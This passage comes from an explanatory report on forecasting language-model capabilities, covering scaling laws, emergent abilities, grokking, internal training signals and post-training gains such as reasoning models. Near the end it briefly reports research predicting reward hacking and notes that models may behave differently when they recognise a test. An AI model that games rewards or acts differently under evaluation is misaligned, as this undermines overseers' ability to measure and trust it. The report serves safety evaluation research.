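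Five months later, researchers at Apple published a much more hopeful result. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss stage and predicted accuracy directly from compute:

−log Q = A/C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing scores zero. The researchers trained their own models, with up to 17 billion parameters, in 130 experiments and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They fitted the formula to results from the smaller training budgets and predicted accuracy for budgets up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was about 2 percentage points, though it was 5.6 on grade-school maths.

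Krajewski and colleagues also ran the two-stage method on their data. Its average error was between 4 and 5 points, compared with 1.5 for the direct formula. On ARC Challenge, a two-stage curve fitted the smaller models better than one of the direct formulas did but predicted the larger models worse. A close fit to past models is therefore weak evidence that a forecast will be right.

The 2025 papers by Lourie and Krajewski conflict less than their titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues kept the data mixture, the architecture and the ratio of text to parameters fixed, and used only results at least five points better than guessing. They also predicted less than one order of magnitude ahead, whereas OpenAI had predicted three. Lourie and colleagues counted how often a trend appears in published results, without first selecting the tasks where it does. Both papers support the view that an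 organisation that controls its own training can often forecast a score a fairly short distance ahead, once it has seen that score rising.

Changing the training data makes these forecasts unreliable. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on a single collection of web text, the models' scores on code and maths fell to chance. In 2026, Lourie and colleagues concluded that models with equal loss have similar capabilities only if their pretraining data is the same. A frontier developer usually changes its data from one model to the next, but it can still make forecasts by training new small models on the new data, if it settles the recipe before starting the large run. People outside the company can't do this and have to guess from models built with the old recipe. Somebody with access to OpenAI's new small models might therefore have foreseen the recent acceleration in its loss.

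### Forecasts that begin after training has started

Developers can improve their forecasts by waiting for early results from the training run. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network, instead of using a fixed formula, to extend the accuracy curves of language models. They trained it on 144 public training runs, covering six model sizes and 24 datasets, with scores on 66 tasks. The network takes a new model's results from the first 20% of its run, along with the model's probabilities on individual tokens, and predicts the rest of the model's accuracy curve.

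The network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curve that predicts accuracy from loss. The comparison favored the older method, because Hu and colleagues gave it the true later loss, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. The network also did well on models unlike those it had trained on, including one with 12 billion parameters, when the largest in its training data had 1 billion. It gives a range as well as a single number, which few of these methods do. Its 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time, so a developer could mostly trust its stated uncertainty.

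Most of the improvement came from seeing the early scores. The method is therefore less useful for deciding whether to start a run, because the forecast is available only after the developer has done a fifth of the training. It was also tested only on classification tasks, in which the model picks an answer.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, looked for a better signal than loss on general text. They give the model a worked solution from a person or a stronger model and examine its predictions at each token. A model that can't solve a problem may still assign high probability to the correct steps when they appear in context. They computed 80 statistics from these predictions, such as how often the solution's next token was among the model's top five predictions, with extra weight on tokens that seemed informative.

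Patel and colleagues fitted curves to the early part of one training run of a 7-billion-parameter model and predicted its accuracy 18 times further into training. Across ten benchmarks, forecasts from the new statistics were off by an average of 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 when they predicted from loss and 5.5 from compute. But the new statistics gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks, and on one of the others they were off by 6.9 points while the forecast from compute alone was almost exactly right. Patel and colleagues had not shown that the curves hold from one model size to another, which a forecast made before training would require.

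They found further evidence against relying on loss when training recipes differ. They ranked 18 models from six families by loss on ordinary web text and compared this with the models' ranking on hard reasoning tests. The correlation was only 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement. A combination of their own statistics had a correlation of 0.81.

### When the small models score zero

Most of these methods need small models that can already do the task a little. The tasks that matter most for safety are often ones that small models can't do at all, and when every small model scores zero, a larger model could still get almost any score.

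In November 2026, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues at Stanford described a partial way round this in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. They made each problem easier by giving the model part of the answer. For example, they might show it the first 30% of a worked solution, show it the whole solution with most of the words blanked out, or let a stronger model influence its choice of each token. With enough help, even weak models score above zero. Accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, and extra help has much the same effect as extra compute. The researchers could therefore use small models to fit a single formula for accuracy based on help and compute, then set the help to zero to predict a large model's unaided accuracy.

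Their best test used Delphi, a series of public models built for research on scaling. The largest, trained with 10^23 FLOP, answered 25.9% of a set of grade-school maths problems correctly. The researchers predicted this score to within 3 points, using models trained with a thousandth of the compute or less. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same small models gave a prediction 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when the fit included models with a tenth of the target's compute. Across five model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In one case, an ordinary fit to the two smallest models in a family predicted that the largest would score nearly 100% on a maths competition, but it scored 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

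This matches the thousandfold distance of OpenAI's HumanEval forecast, on a task where the small models almost never succeeded. But it depended on averaging. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained several copies of most of the small Delphi models, and with only one copy of each, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. Over long distances, the forecasts from two of their ways of giving hints were also well off, one too high and one too low, and were accurate only when averaged together.

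They also forecast results for large models that already existed, and they chose the shape of their curve after seeing how accuracy behaved across whole model families, including the largest members. The other studies of public models have a similar weakness, since holding back a known result is a milder test than predicting one that nobody has yet. Although OpenAI left out a lot, it registered its 2023 forecasts before the results were known.

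### From a benchmark to a dangerous capability

None of this work forecasts a dangerous capability. Van Adrichem and colleagues mention such forecasts as a reason to want better scaling laws, but didn't try their method on safety tests.

One obstacle is that a test may have too few items. HumanEval and the maths benchmarks have many short problems that a computer can grade in seconds. A test of whether a model can break into a company's network might consist of ten long exercises. If a model's true success rate is 30% and testers run each exercise once, the measured rate will typically be off by about 14 points. That error is larger than nearly all the forecasting errors above, and it affects every point on the curve.

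Running the exercises more often is expensive. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at a simulated cyberattack designed by the UK's AI Security Institute costs 3,000 to 5,000 dollars with a frontier model. OpenAI's method needs at least one success from every model in the fit. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, testers would have to make about 30,000 attempts to be 95% sure of seeing a success, which would cost at least 90 million dollars for a single exercise at frontier prices. Smaller models cost much less to run, but they may never succeed. Testers would then have to leave the exercise out, as OpenAI did with the 15 hardest HumanEval problems, even though safety teams most want to know about the hardest tasks.

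Post-training also makes scores harder to forecast. OpenAI could largely ignore it in 2023 because GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training. Later models gained far more from it, and a forecast fitted to pretrained models leaves those gains out. Krajewski and colleagues list this as a limit of their formula. The Stanford researchers did include post-trained models, but each family came from a single developer that had already settled on its post-training. A developer planning its next system may not have done so yet.

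The newest methods also depend on worked solutions, which are easy to get for school mathematics. Writing a complete and correct solution for a biological weapon would be dangerous, and very few people could check it. Patel and colleagues had not tested their statistics on agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that hints could work there too, by replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish. If no AI system has yet done the task, a human expert would have to supply the successful attempt.

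## Abilities that appear suddenly, and warning signs inside a training run

OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's HumanEval score because its small models already solved some of the problems. Nine months before GPT-4 came out, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) listed dozens of abilities that were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, which it called emergent. Typically, scores on these abilities stay close to random guessing while training compute grows by a factor of ten or a hundred, then rise steeply. A forecast that extended the flat part of the curve would therefore predict no improvement.

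One example was a test of adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, then suddenly did much better. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at about 10^23 FLOP, so a forecast based on GPT-3 would have been too low by a factor of five.

Even a model's developers can misread a flat performance curve. The largest GPT-3, trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's researchers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general kind, with about eight times as much compute, and it did better than chance without the changes OpenAI had suggested.

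### Whether the jumps come from the metric

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo asked, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, whether the models were really changing suddenly. Most of these tests give no credit for a partly correct answer. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets an answer of L tokens entirely right with probability p^L. For a ten-token answer, this gives:

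| Accuracy per token | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

The first model was already getting eight tokens out of ten right, but someone who saw only the middle column would think the second model had gained an ability that the first lacked.

Small tests make this worse. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.5 gets a ten-token answer right about once in a thousand attempts, so on a test of 100 questions it will usually score zero.

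Schaeffer and his co-authors checked both points on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Performance improved smoothly with model size when they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but asked many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, came from two ways of scoring, exact match and right or wrong on multiple choice. In image models, they made abilities seem to appear suddenly by scoring harshly enough.

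Wei and colleagues had already noticed part of this. On six of their tasks, loss improved in small models whose scores were flat. But they couldn't use the loss to predict the scale at which the scores would rise.

The argument about metrics helps forecasters, because it gives them a smooth trend to extend. OpenAI used the same idea when it forecast the logarithm of GPT-4's pass rate. The argument is less reassuring about danger, because many real outcomes are all-or-nothing too. If a cyberattack takes ten steps and fails when any step fails, a model that improves from 0.80 to 0.95 per step goes from completing 11% of its attacks to completing 60%. The forecast also has to be very accurate. If a developer predicts 0.95 per step but the true value could be between 0.92 and 0.98, the chance of completing the attack could be anywhere from 43% to 82%.

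Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim to have explained every jump. They wrote that some emergent abilities might be genuine.

### Jumps that remain under smoother metrics

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found some sudden abilities that look genuine. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and compared them by pretraining loss instead of size. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores improved steadily as loss fell. The other four were exam questions and maths word problems, in English and in Chinese. Models did no better than guessing on these until their loss fell to about 2.2, after which their scores climbed. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size.

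Du and colleagues then tried smoother metrics on the two sets of exam questions. The probability that a model gave to the correct choice also stayed flat until the loss reached about 2.2. The Brier score, which here adds up the squared errors on all four choices, began to improve earlier. But before the threshold it got no better than 0.75, the score for giving every choice a probability of 25%. The models were becoming less confident in wrong answers without getting better at finding the right one, so a smoothly improving metric can also be misleading.

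Other small experiments had similar results. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures jumped at the same time. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), toy models of different sizes learned to recall earlier sequences when they reached about the same loss, except for the smallest model in one comparison.

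If abilities have loss thresholds, a developer who knew the threshold for a dangerous ability could forecast that ability fairly well, because loss is the easiest thing to forecast. But Du and colleagues found the figure of 2.2 only after their models had passed it. Other companies also can't apply the figure to their own models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developer splits it into tokens. Du and colleagues add that nobody knows whether larger models will have further thresholds.

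Whether a model gains an ability can also depend on chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition using hundreds of different random seeds, which set a model's starting weights and the order in which it sees the data. The models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit ones. At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with some models succeeding and others failing even though only the seed differed. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error.

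As the models grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Researchers usually train one model of each size, so they could see either a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on their random seeds. The results also fit a minimum size. No model with too few layers could do the longer additions, and some runs succeeded as soon as there were enough layers, well before most runs did.

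Zhao and colleagues saw something similar in language models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced some of the final weights with random ones and retrained 80 copies on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the copies of the smaller model split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it hadn't learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, and the other scored at least as well as guessing. The larger model reliably learned the format. The experiment is weak evidence about frontier models because answering in the right format is a modest skill and retraining the last part of a model isn't the same as training one from scratch.

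A forecast from a few small runs seems best stated as a probability. Suppose an ability appears in 10% of runs at some small size. A developer who trains five models of that size has a 59% chance of seeing it in none of them, and could then easily conclude that the ability is still far away.

### Fine-tuning small models to predict larger ones

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues tried to predict when an ability would suddenly appear, using only models that did not yet have it. They noticed that fine-tuning on examples of a task lets weaker models do it, and that the more examples there are, the weaker the model can be. So they measured how strong a model had to be to do the task after different amounts of fine-tuning, and extended that trend to a model with no fine-tuning.

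They began with checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. These came from OpenLLaMA, a public family of models, in its version with 3 billion parameters. The checkpoints did no better than guessing on four benchmarks, apart from three that scored slightly above it on maths problems, at under 3%. The researchers fine-tuned the checkpoints on different amounts of data, often only a few hundred examples, and fitted this formula to the results:

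score = A · max(E(D) − L, 0) + B

L is the checkpoint's pretraining loss, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, B is roughly the score from guessing, and A is how steeply the score climbs once it starts. E(D) is the loss at which the climb starts. It follows its own curve:

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are fitted numbers. Setting D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the loss at which a model should begin to succeed without fine-tuning. The method also gives a range of likely values for that loss.

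Snell and colleagues checked the predictions against versions of OpenLLaMA with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 nats of the true loss (nats are the units of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms). They then left out the stronger checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, it worked with 4.3 times less compute than the first successful model had used. The reduction was 3.9 times for grade-school maths, 2.3 for judging grammar and 1.9 for common-sense questions. On the maths problems, one forecast narrowly failed, although the forecasts on either side of it succeeded.

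A fourfold lead is useful, but a developer whose next model will use ten times as much compute as the last could get no warning. Snell and colleagues point out that their lead is much smaller than OpenAI's thousandfold one. Van Adrichem and colleagues later matched OpenAI's lead by giving small models hints.

The method worked in one case where the training data changed. OpenLLaMA's second version differed from the first only in its training text, and Snell and colleagues correctly predicted that it would begin to succeed on MMLU at a higher loss than the first version did, measured on the same test text. This is encouraging because many forecasts for ordinary benchmarks fail when the data changes.

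Snell and colleagues also made one forecast that they had no model large enough to check. All three public LLaMA 2 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, failed almost completely on APPS, a set of hard programming problems. The forecast was that a LLaMA 2 model would begin to succeed at around 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. The predicted loss was only 0.15 nats below that of the 70-billion-parameter model, so an error of 0.1 nats, which counted as a success on the other benchmarks, could mean a very different model size here.

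Larger models were known to succeed on all four benchmarks in the main test, so the results don't show how often the method would predict an ability that never arrives. The method could also miss abilities that combine many skills, such as working as an agent, because fine-tuning on one narrow task may not bring them out. To use it on a dangerous task, somebody would have to write the fine-tuning examples and then train models to do the task.

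Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning moves the point at which an ability appears. It may speed up a change that would have come later, or it may bring out an ability the small model already had. In the second case, the experiment also tests the current model. If a few hundred examples are enough to make that model dangerous, anyone who can fine-tune it could do the same, so the developer has to worry about the current model as well as the next one.

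### Induction heads

A developer can also watch a single model as it trains. Researchers have found several internal changes that accompany a new ability, and the best-known example is the formation of induction heads. An attention head is a component of a language model that controls how much each token draws on the tokens before it. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared in a story, an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs". The induction head works with a head in an earlier layer, which gives each token information about the one before it.

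Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 models through training, from tiny ones with a single layer to full-scale language models. To find induction heads, they gave the models repeated sequences of random tokens and measured whether each head attended to the token that had followed the current one earlier in the sequence. They also measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, by comparing loss at the 500th token with loss at the 50th.

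In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved sharply between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. The models' advantage in predicting the later token over the earlier one rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the overall loss curve had a small bump. For large models, this was 1–2% of the way through training.

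In small models, induction heads caused much of the improvement in in-context learning. When Olsson and colleagues removed the heads from finished models, in-context learning got much worse. When they changed the architecture so that one layer could do what normally takes two, one-layer models gained the ability too, and deeper models gained it sooner. For large models they found only a correlation. In some cases they had only about 15 checkpoints from the whole run, so they couldn't time the change precisely.

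This signal gives no advance warning, because the heads appeared during the same part of training as the ability. A developer who knew what to look for could have noticed the change with nearly all of the training still to go, but the researchers worked out what the bump meant by studying models that had already passed it.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the time at which an ability appears also varies from run to run. The study used public models of 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smallest models never learned it, but all models with at least 160 million parameters did. The ability appeared abruptly, at different points in different runs, and earlier on average in larger models.

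In each case they compared the first checkpoint that could do the task with the one before it, usually 1,000 training steps earlier. Copying the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one recovered most of the improvement. This is strong evidence that the earlier model lacked those patterns. The method can't predict the ability, because the patterns have to come from a model that already has it.

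### Grokking and progress measures

Grokking is the clearest example of an internal change that comes before an ability appears. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported it in *Grokking*, using small networks trained on artificial problems. A network learns its training examples perfectly but does no better than chance on new ones. If training continues, it suddenly starts to get the new ones right much later.

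*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains what was happening inside one such network. The network had a single layer and learned addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 50 = 37. The researchers trained it on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. It soon answered all of these correctly, but it failed on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

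Nanda and colleagues analysed the finished network and found that it turned each number into a rotation around a circle and added the rotations, using five particular frequencies. They could then measure how much of this method was already present at earlier checkpoints, using two "progress measures". *Restricted loss* is the network's loss when every frequency except those five is removed, which shows how well the general method works by itself. *Excluded loss* is the loss when only those five are removed, which shows how well the network does without that method.

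Both measures changed steadily before the jump. The network first memorised its examples, then gradually built the general method alongside the memorised answers, and finally lost the memorised answers. Its accuracy on new pairs jumped only in the last phase, when the general method was already in place. For a good part of the run, the network would have failed an ordinary test even though it had built most of the general method.

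A useful warning would look like this, but nobody watching the run could have had it. Nanda and colleagues calculated the measures from the five frequencies, which they got from the finished network. Someone who didn't know what method the network would learn would not have known what to track.

It is also unclear how far findings about grokking apply to large language models. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking with images, language and molecules, so it isn't limited to arithmetic. They could also eliminate it in arithmetic, which suggests that the long delay depends on how researchers set up the training. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, note that grokking experiments differ from language-model pretraining in the amount of data and the number of passes over it,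 among other things, and report that nobody has shown that the numerical findings carry over to pretraining.

### The local learning coefficient

Researchers can also look for change without knowing which ability is forming, by measuring the local learning coefficient. This describes how precisely a model's weights have to be set to keep its loss low. The nearby weight settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the current minimum form a region. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the coefficient.

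Suppose a model has only two weights, x and y, and its loss is x² + y². The region is a circle with area πε, so λ is 1, and making ε ten times smaller makes the region ten times smaller. If the loss is x², y can take any value without changing the loss. The region then shrinks by a factor of only about 3.2, and λ is 1/2. If the loss is x⁴, it shrinks by a factor of 1.8, and λ is 1/4. A low coefficient means many changes to the weights make little difference to the loss, and a rising one suggests the model is building structure that depends on more exact weights. Researchers can't calculate the coefficient exactly for a real model, so they estimate it by sampling weights near the current ones.

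*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked the coefficient as two small models trained, a two-layer language model and one that learned linear regression from examples in its input. The researchers divided training into stages at the points where the coefficient levelled off or changed direction. Most stages matched a recognisable change in the model's internal structure and behaviour.

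Unlike a progress measure, the coefficient can be used without first understanding the finished ability. But it doesn't identify what is changing or whether the change matters. A turning point is also hard to recognise until the curve has clearly turned, and by then the new stage has begun. Barez and colleagues write that researchers have matched the coefficient to known events only after training, and that nobody has yet used it to predict a transition.

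### Whether any of these signals works as a warning

Some internal changes come early enough to be useful. Besides grokking, Barez and colleagues describe a language model that developed attention patterns for syntax before its scores on a grammar test improved. When researchers suppressed the patterns, the improvement came later. In another case, circuits for recalling facts formed while the model's factual knowledge was barely improving, and its knowledge then improved rapidly.

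For nearly all this evidence, though, researchers already knew the ability had appeared when they searched the saved checkpoints for something that had changed beforehand. In a network with millions of weights, they could probably find something that changed before almost any event. Such findings don't meet the standard for early warnings in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, which requires criteria fixed in advance and a count of false alarms.

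False alarms would matter more for a developer who doesn't know which ability to expect. Suppose a laboratory tracks 200 internal signals, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm during a run. If the signals are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%. The laboratory could ignore isolated alarms, but an isolated alarm might well be the first sign of a new ability.

Researchers have recently made more practical attempts at forecasting, mostly about bad behaviour that appears after pretraining. Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 study of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn high rewards while the real quality of its work falls. The researchers predicted future reward hacking from signals such as how varied the model's outputs were. Given one case that led to reward hacking and one that didn't, their method ranked the first as riskier 82% of the time, compared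 with 50% by chance. Other researchers used a model's internal activity to predict whether fine-tuning would make it misbehave broadly, and some made useful predictions before the fine-tuning began.

A 2025 method in the same survey estimates how often a model will do something rare and harmful after release, such as helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis. It extrapolates from a small sample of queries to as many as a thousand times that number. This could help a developer decide whether to release a model, but the model must already exist.

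None of these is a prediction that a large model still in training is about to gain a dangerous ability. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues reported no case of a correct prediction of this kind made from internal signals. They also found no published system that monitors a large training run, compares a signal with limits set in advance, intervenes when the signal crosses them, and checks that the intervention worked. Companies may have unpublished methods, but outsiders can't assess any forecasts made with them.

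A signal that appears at the same time as an ability comes too late to inform the decision to start a run, but it could still lead a developer to pause before staff use the model internally. For many abilities, testing each checkpoint directly would be simpler and serve the same purpose. Internal signals would be most useful where tests are weakest, such as when a model has an ability that testers haven't managed to elicit, or behaves differently because it recognises the test.

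Developers could use harmless abilities to test the signals before a dangerous ability appears. Before a large run, they could record which abilities they expect, the loss at which each should appear, and which internal change should come first, much as OpenAI did with HumanEval scores. They could then publish the predictions that failed along with those that succeeded.

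## From GPT-4o to o1: more capability from a similar base model

Even a perfect forecast of GPT-4o's abilities during pretraining, and perfect tests of the finished model before its release in May 2024, would have been out of date by September, when OpenAI began releasing o1, its first reasoning model. o1 seems to have started from much the same pretrained model, or base model, as GPT-4o, and was trained further to work through problems step by step. On coding problems from the site Codeforces, GPT-4o placed in the 11th percentile of human competitors and an early version of o1 placed in the 62nd, according to *Reasoning models beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 transformed the industry*, a review from DeepLearning.AI.

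### Equal loss, unequal capability

For two years, outsiders could only guess how much of this improvement came after pretraining. In December 2026, Kaplan set the pretraining losses of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models beside their scores on a capability index, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of his post, gives these figures:

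| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's losses and Anthropic's are on different scales.

OpenAI took the opposite approach to o1 with GPT-4.5, giving it roughly ten times more pretraining than earlier models, and then quietly retired it, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points below it. Compared with GPT-4o, its loss was 0.028 lower and its score 10 points higher. A straight line through those two models would reach o1's score only at a loss of about 0.861, and o3's at about 0.842. Two models are a poor basis for a line, but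 any forecast based on loss alone would have given o1 the same score as GPT-4o, 15.5 points too low.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan concludes loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. Kaplan uses this as part of his argument against relying on OpenAI's proposed limits on pretraining loss.

The figures have some weaknesses. Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public one. OpenAI's set of unseen code is small, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), mentions a concern that the losses may not account for a change in how OpenAI split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Neither problem explains the gap between GPT-4o and o1, which came after the change. The index is also less certain for the highest-scoring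 models. Anthropic's version and the public one from Epoch AI, a research institute, differ by less than two points for GPT-4o but by more than seven for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026.

If the losses are right, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 were nearly equal in pretraining despite being almost three years apart, and thezvi infers that OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from training after pretraining. But since early 2026, OpenAI's loss has fallen much faster, and METR found no similar acceleration in the capability index, 机器之心 reports.

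### Where the extra capability comes from

The simplest method is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks the model to think step by step. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. If it has to answer a long multiplication immediately, it must do all the computation within a few tokens. If it writes out intermediate results, it gets more computation and can use those results in later steps. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) point out in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that chain-of-thought prompting usually helps larger models more, and that many such methods work only once a model is large enough. Experiments on small models can therefore miss the gain.

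Reinforcement learning improves the written reasoning. Developers give the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions with known answers, and reward the attempts that succeed. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports long, log-linear gains from this stage, meaning that the score rises by about the same amount each time the training effort is multiplied by a given factor. A trend that regular could help a forecaster, but only once someone has started the reinforcement learning, at least on a smaller model, and has results to extrapolate from.

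A developer or user can also let the finished model do more computation at answer time. The model can make one long attempt, in which it explores and fixes mistakes, or many separate ones. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts, though this helps only if somebody can recognise the success. The original GPT-4 gained little from longer thinking, according to Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models*. Experiments on GPT-4 would therefore have wrongly suggested that answer-time computation was little cause for concern, because the gains depended on training a model to use it.

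Tools and scaffolding let a model do things it would do badly by only writing text. On a hard test of technical expertise, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 17.7% with tools, more than 3 points higher than without them. Scaffolding can also organise copies of a model into a team of agents, where one copy hands parts of a task to the others and collects the results. In 2025, most such teams relied on elaborate prompts, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* predicted that developers would soon train agents to work together. If they do, testing a team of agents without that training may understate what the same base model could do with it, just as tests of GPT-4 understated what longer thinking would add.

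### Compute-equivalent gain

Gains on different benchmarks are hard to compare, so Davidson and colleagues convert them into training compute. They measure the score that a model trained with compute C reaches with the improvement, then estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the improvement would need to reach the same score. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

One example was Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that researchers had fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge, maths and questions about dates. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the fine-tuning improved Toolformer's results on these benchmarks at least as much as a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. The fine-tuning used only about 0.1% as much compute as Toolformer's original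 training.

Most of the techniques in their survey had a gain above 5. Chain-of-thought prompting had a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks. It added no training cost but made each answer about ten times as expensive. An agent scaffold had a gain of more than 10 on HumanEval but made each answer about 80 times as expensive. Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other people's published results and had little confidence in any single one. The gains were also narrow. Giving a model a calculator doesn't make it better at history, and fine-tuning a model to follow instructions had a gain of over 3,900 at following instructions but none on many other benchmarks.

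Two years later, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the same idea to o1. It fitted a curve from training compute to score for ordinary GPT models, then used the curve to estimate how much compute such a model would need to match o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the estimate was about 9 times GPT-4o's training compute. Epoch thought o1's extra training had probably added less than 20% to the compute used.

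Across several benchmarks and models, the central estimate was about 10, but for Claude it ranged from 1 to 100. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about half the gain came from reasoning training and half from longer thinking. That calculation assumed that Claude 3.7 was Claude 3.5 with extra training. This was a guess at the time, but the equal losses Kaplan later published make it more plausible.

Someone who knew in advance that reasoning training was worth a factor of 10 would still not have known which abilities it would improve. Maths improved a lot, while guessing where a photograph was taken and writing fiction hardly changed. Epoch's best explanation was that programs can easily check maths answers, which gives a clear training signal. About 10% of the benchmarks it examined showed essentially no improvement.

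Forecasters can try to account for typical post-training gains. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used scores from thousands of public models to estimate the best score that post-training could achieve from a base model with a given amount of compute. They defined "best" as the 98th percentile to limit the influence of outliers. They fitted a curve to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve was within about 2 percentage points of the expected 98%, but on hard maths problems, newer models kept scoring above it.

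This is useful because the best post-trained scores followed compute more consistently than the base models' scores did. But the method assumes that post-training stays roughly as good as it has been, and the method failed on maths, where reinforcement learning has helped most. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new kind of post-training recipe could raise the whole curve. Forecasters would discover this when models began to exceed the curve.

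### What larger token budgets bring out

A model that reasons at length uses many tokens, and testers usually limit how many it may use. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how much these limits matter. The study tested up to 12 models with limits of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark. For the non-cyber tests, this was ten to a thousand times the usual allowance. The models summarised their working notes when these grew too long, then carried on. They could also submit an answer, learn whether it was right, and try again.

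More tokens raised scores substantially on cybersecurity, maths and some programming tasks. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. Newer models generally gained more from a large budget than older ones, so a fixed limit increasingly understates what models can do as they advance.

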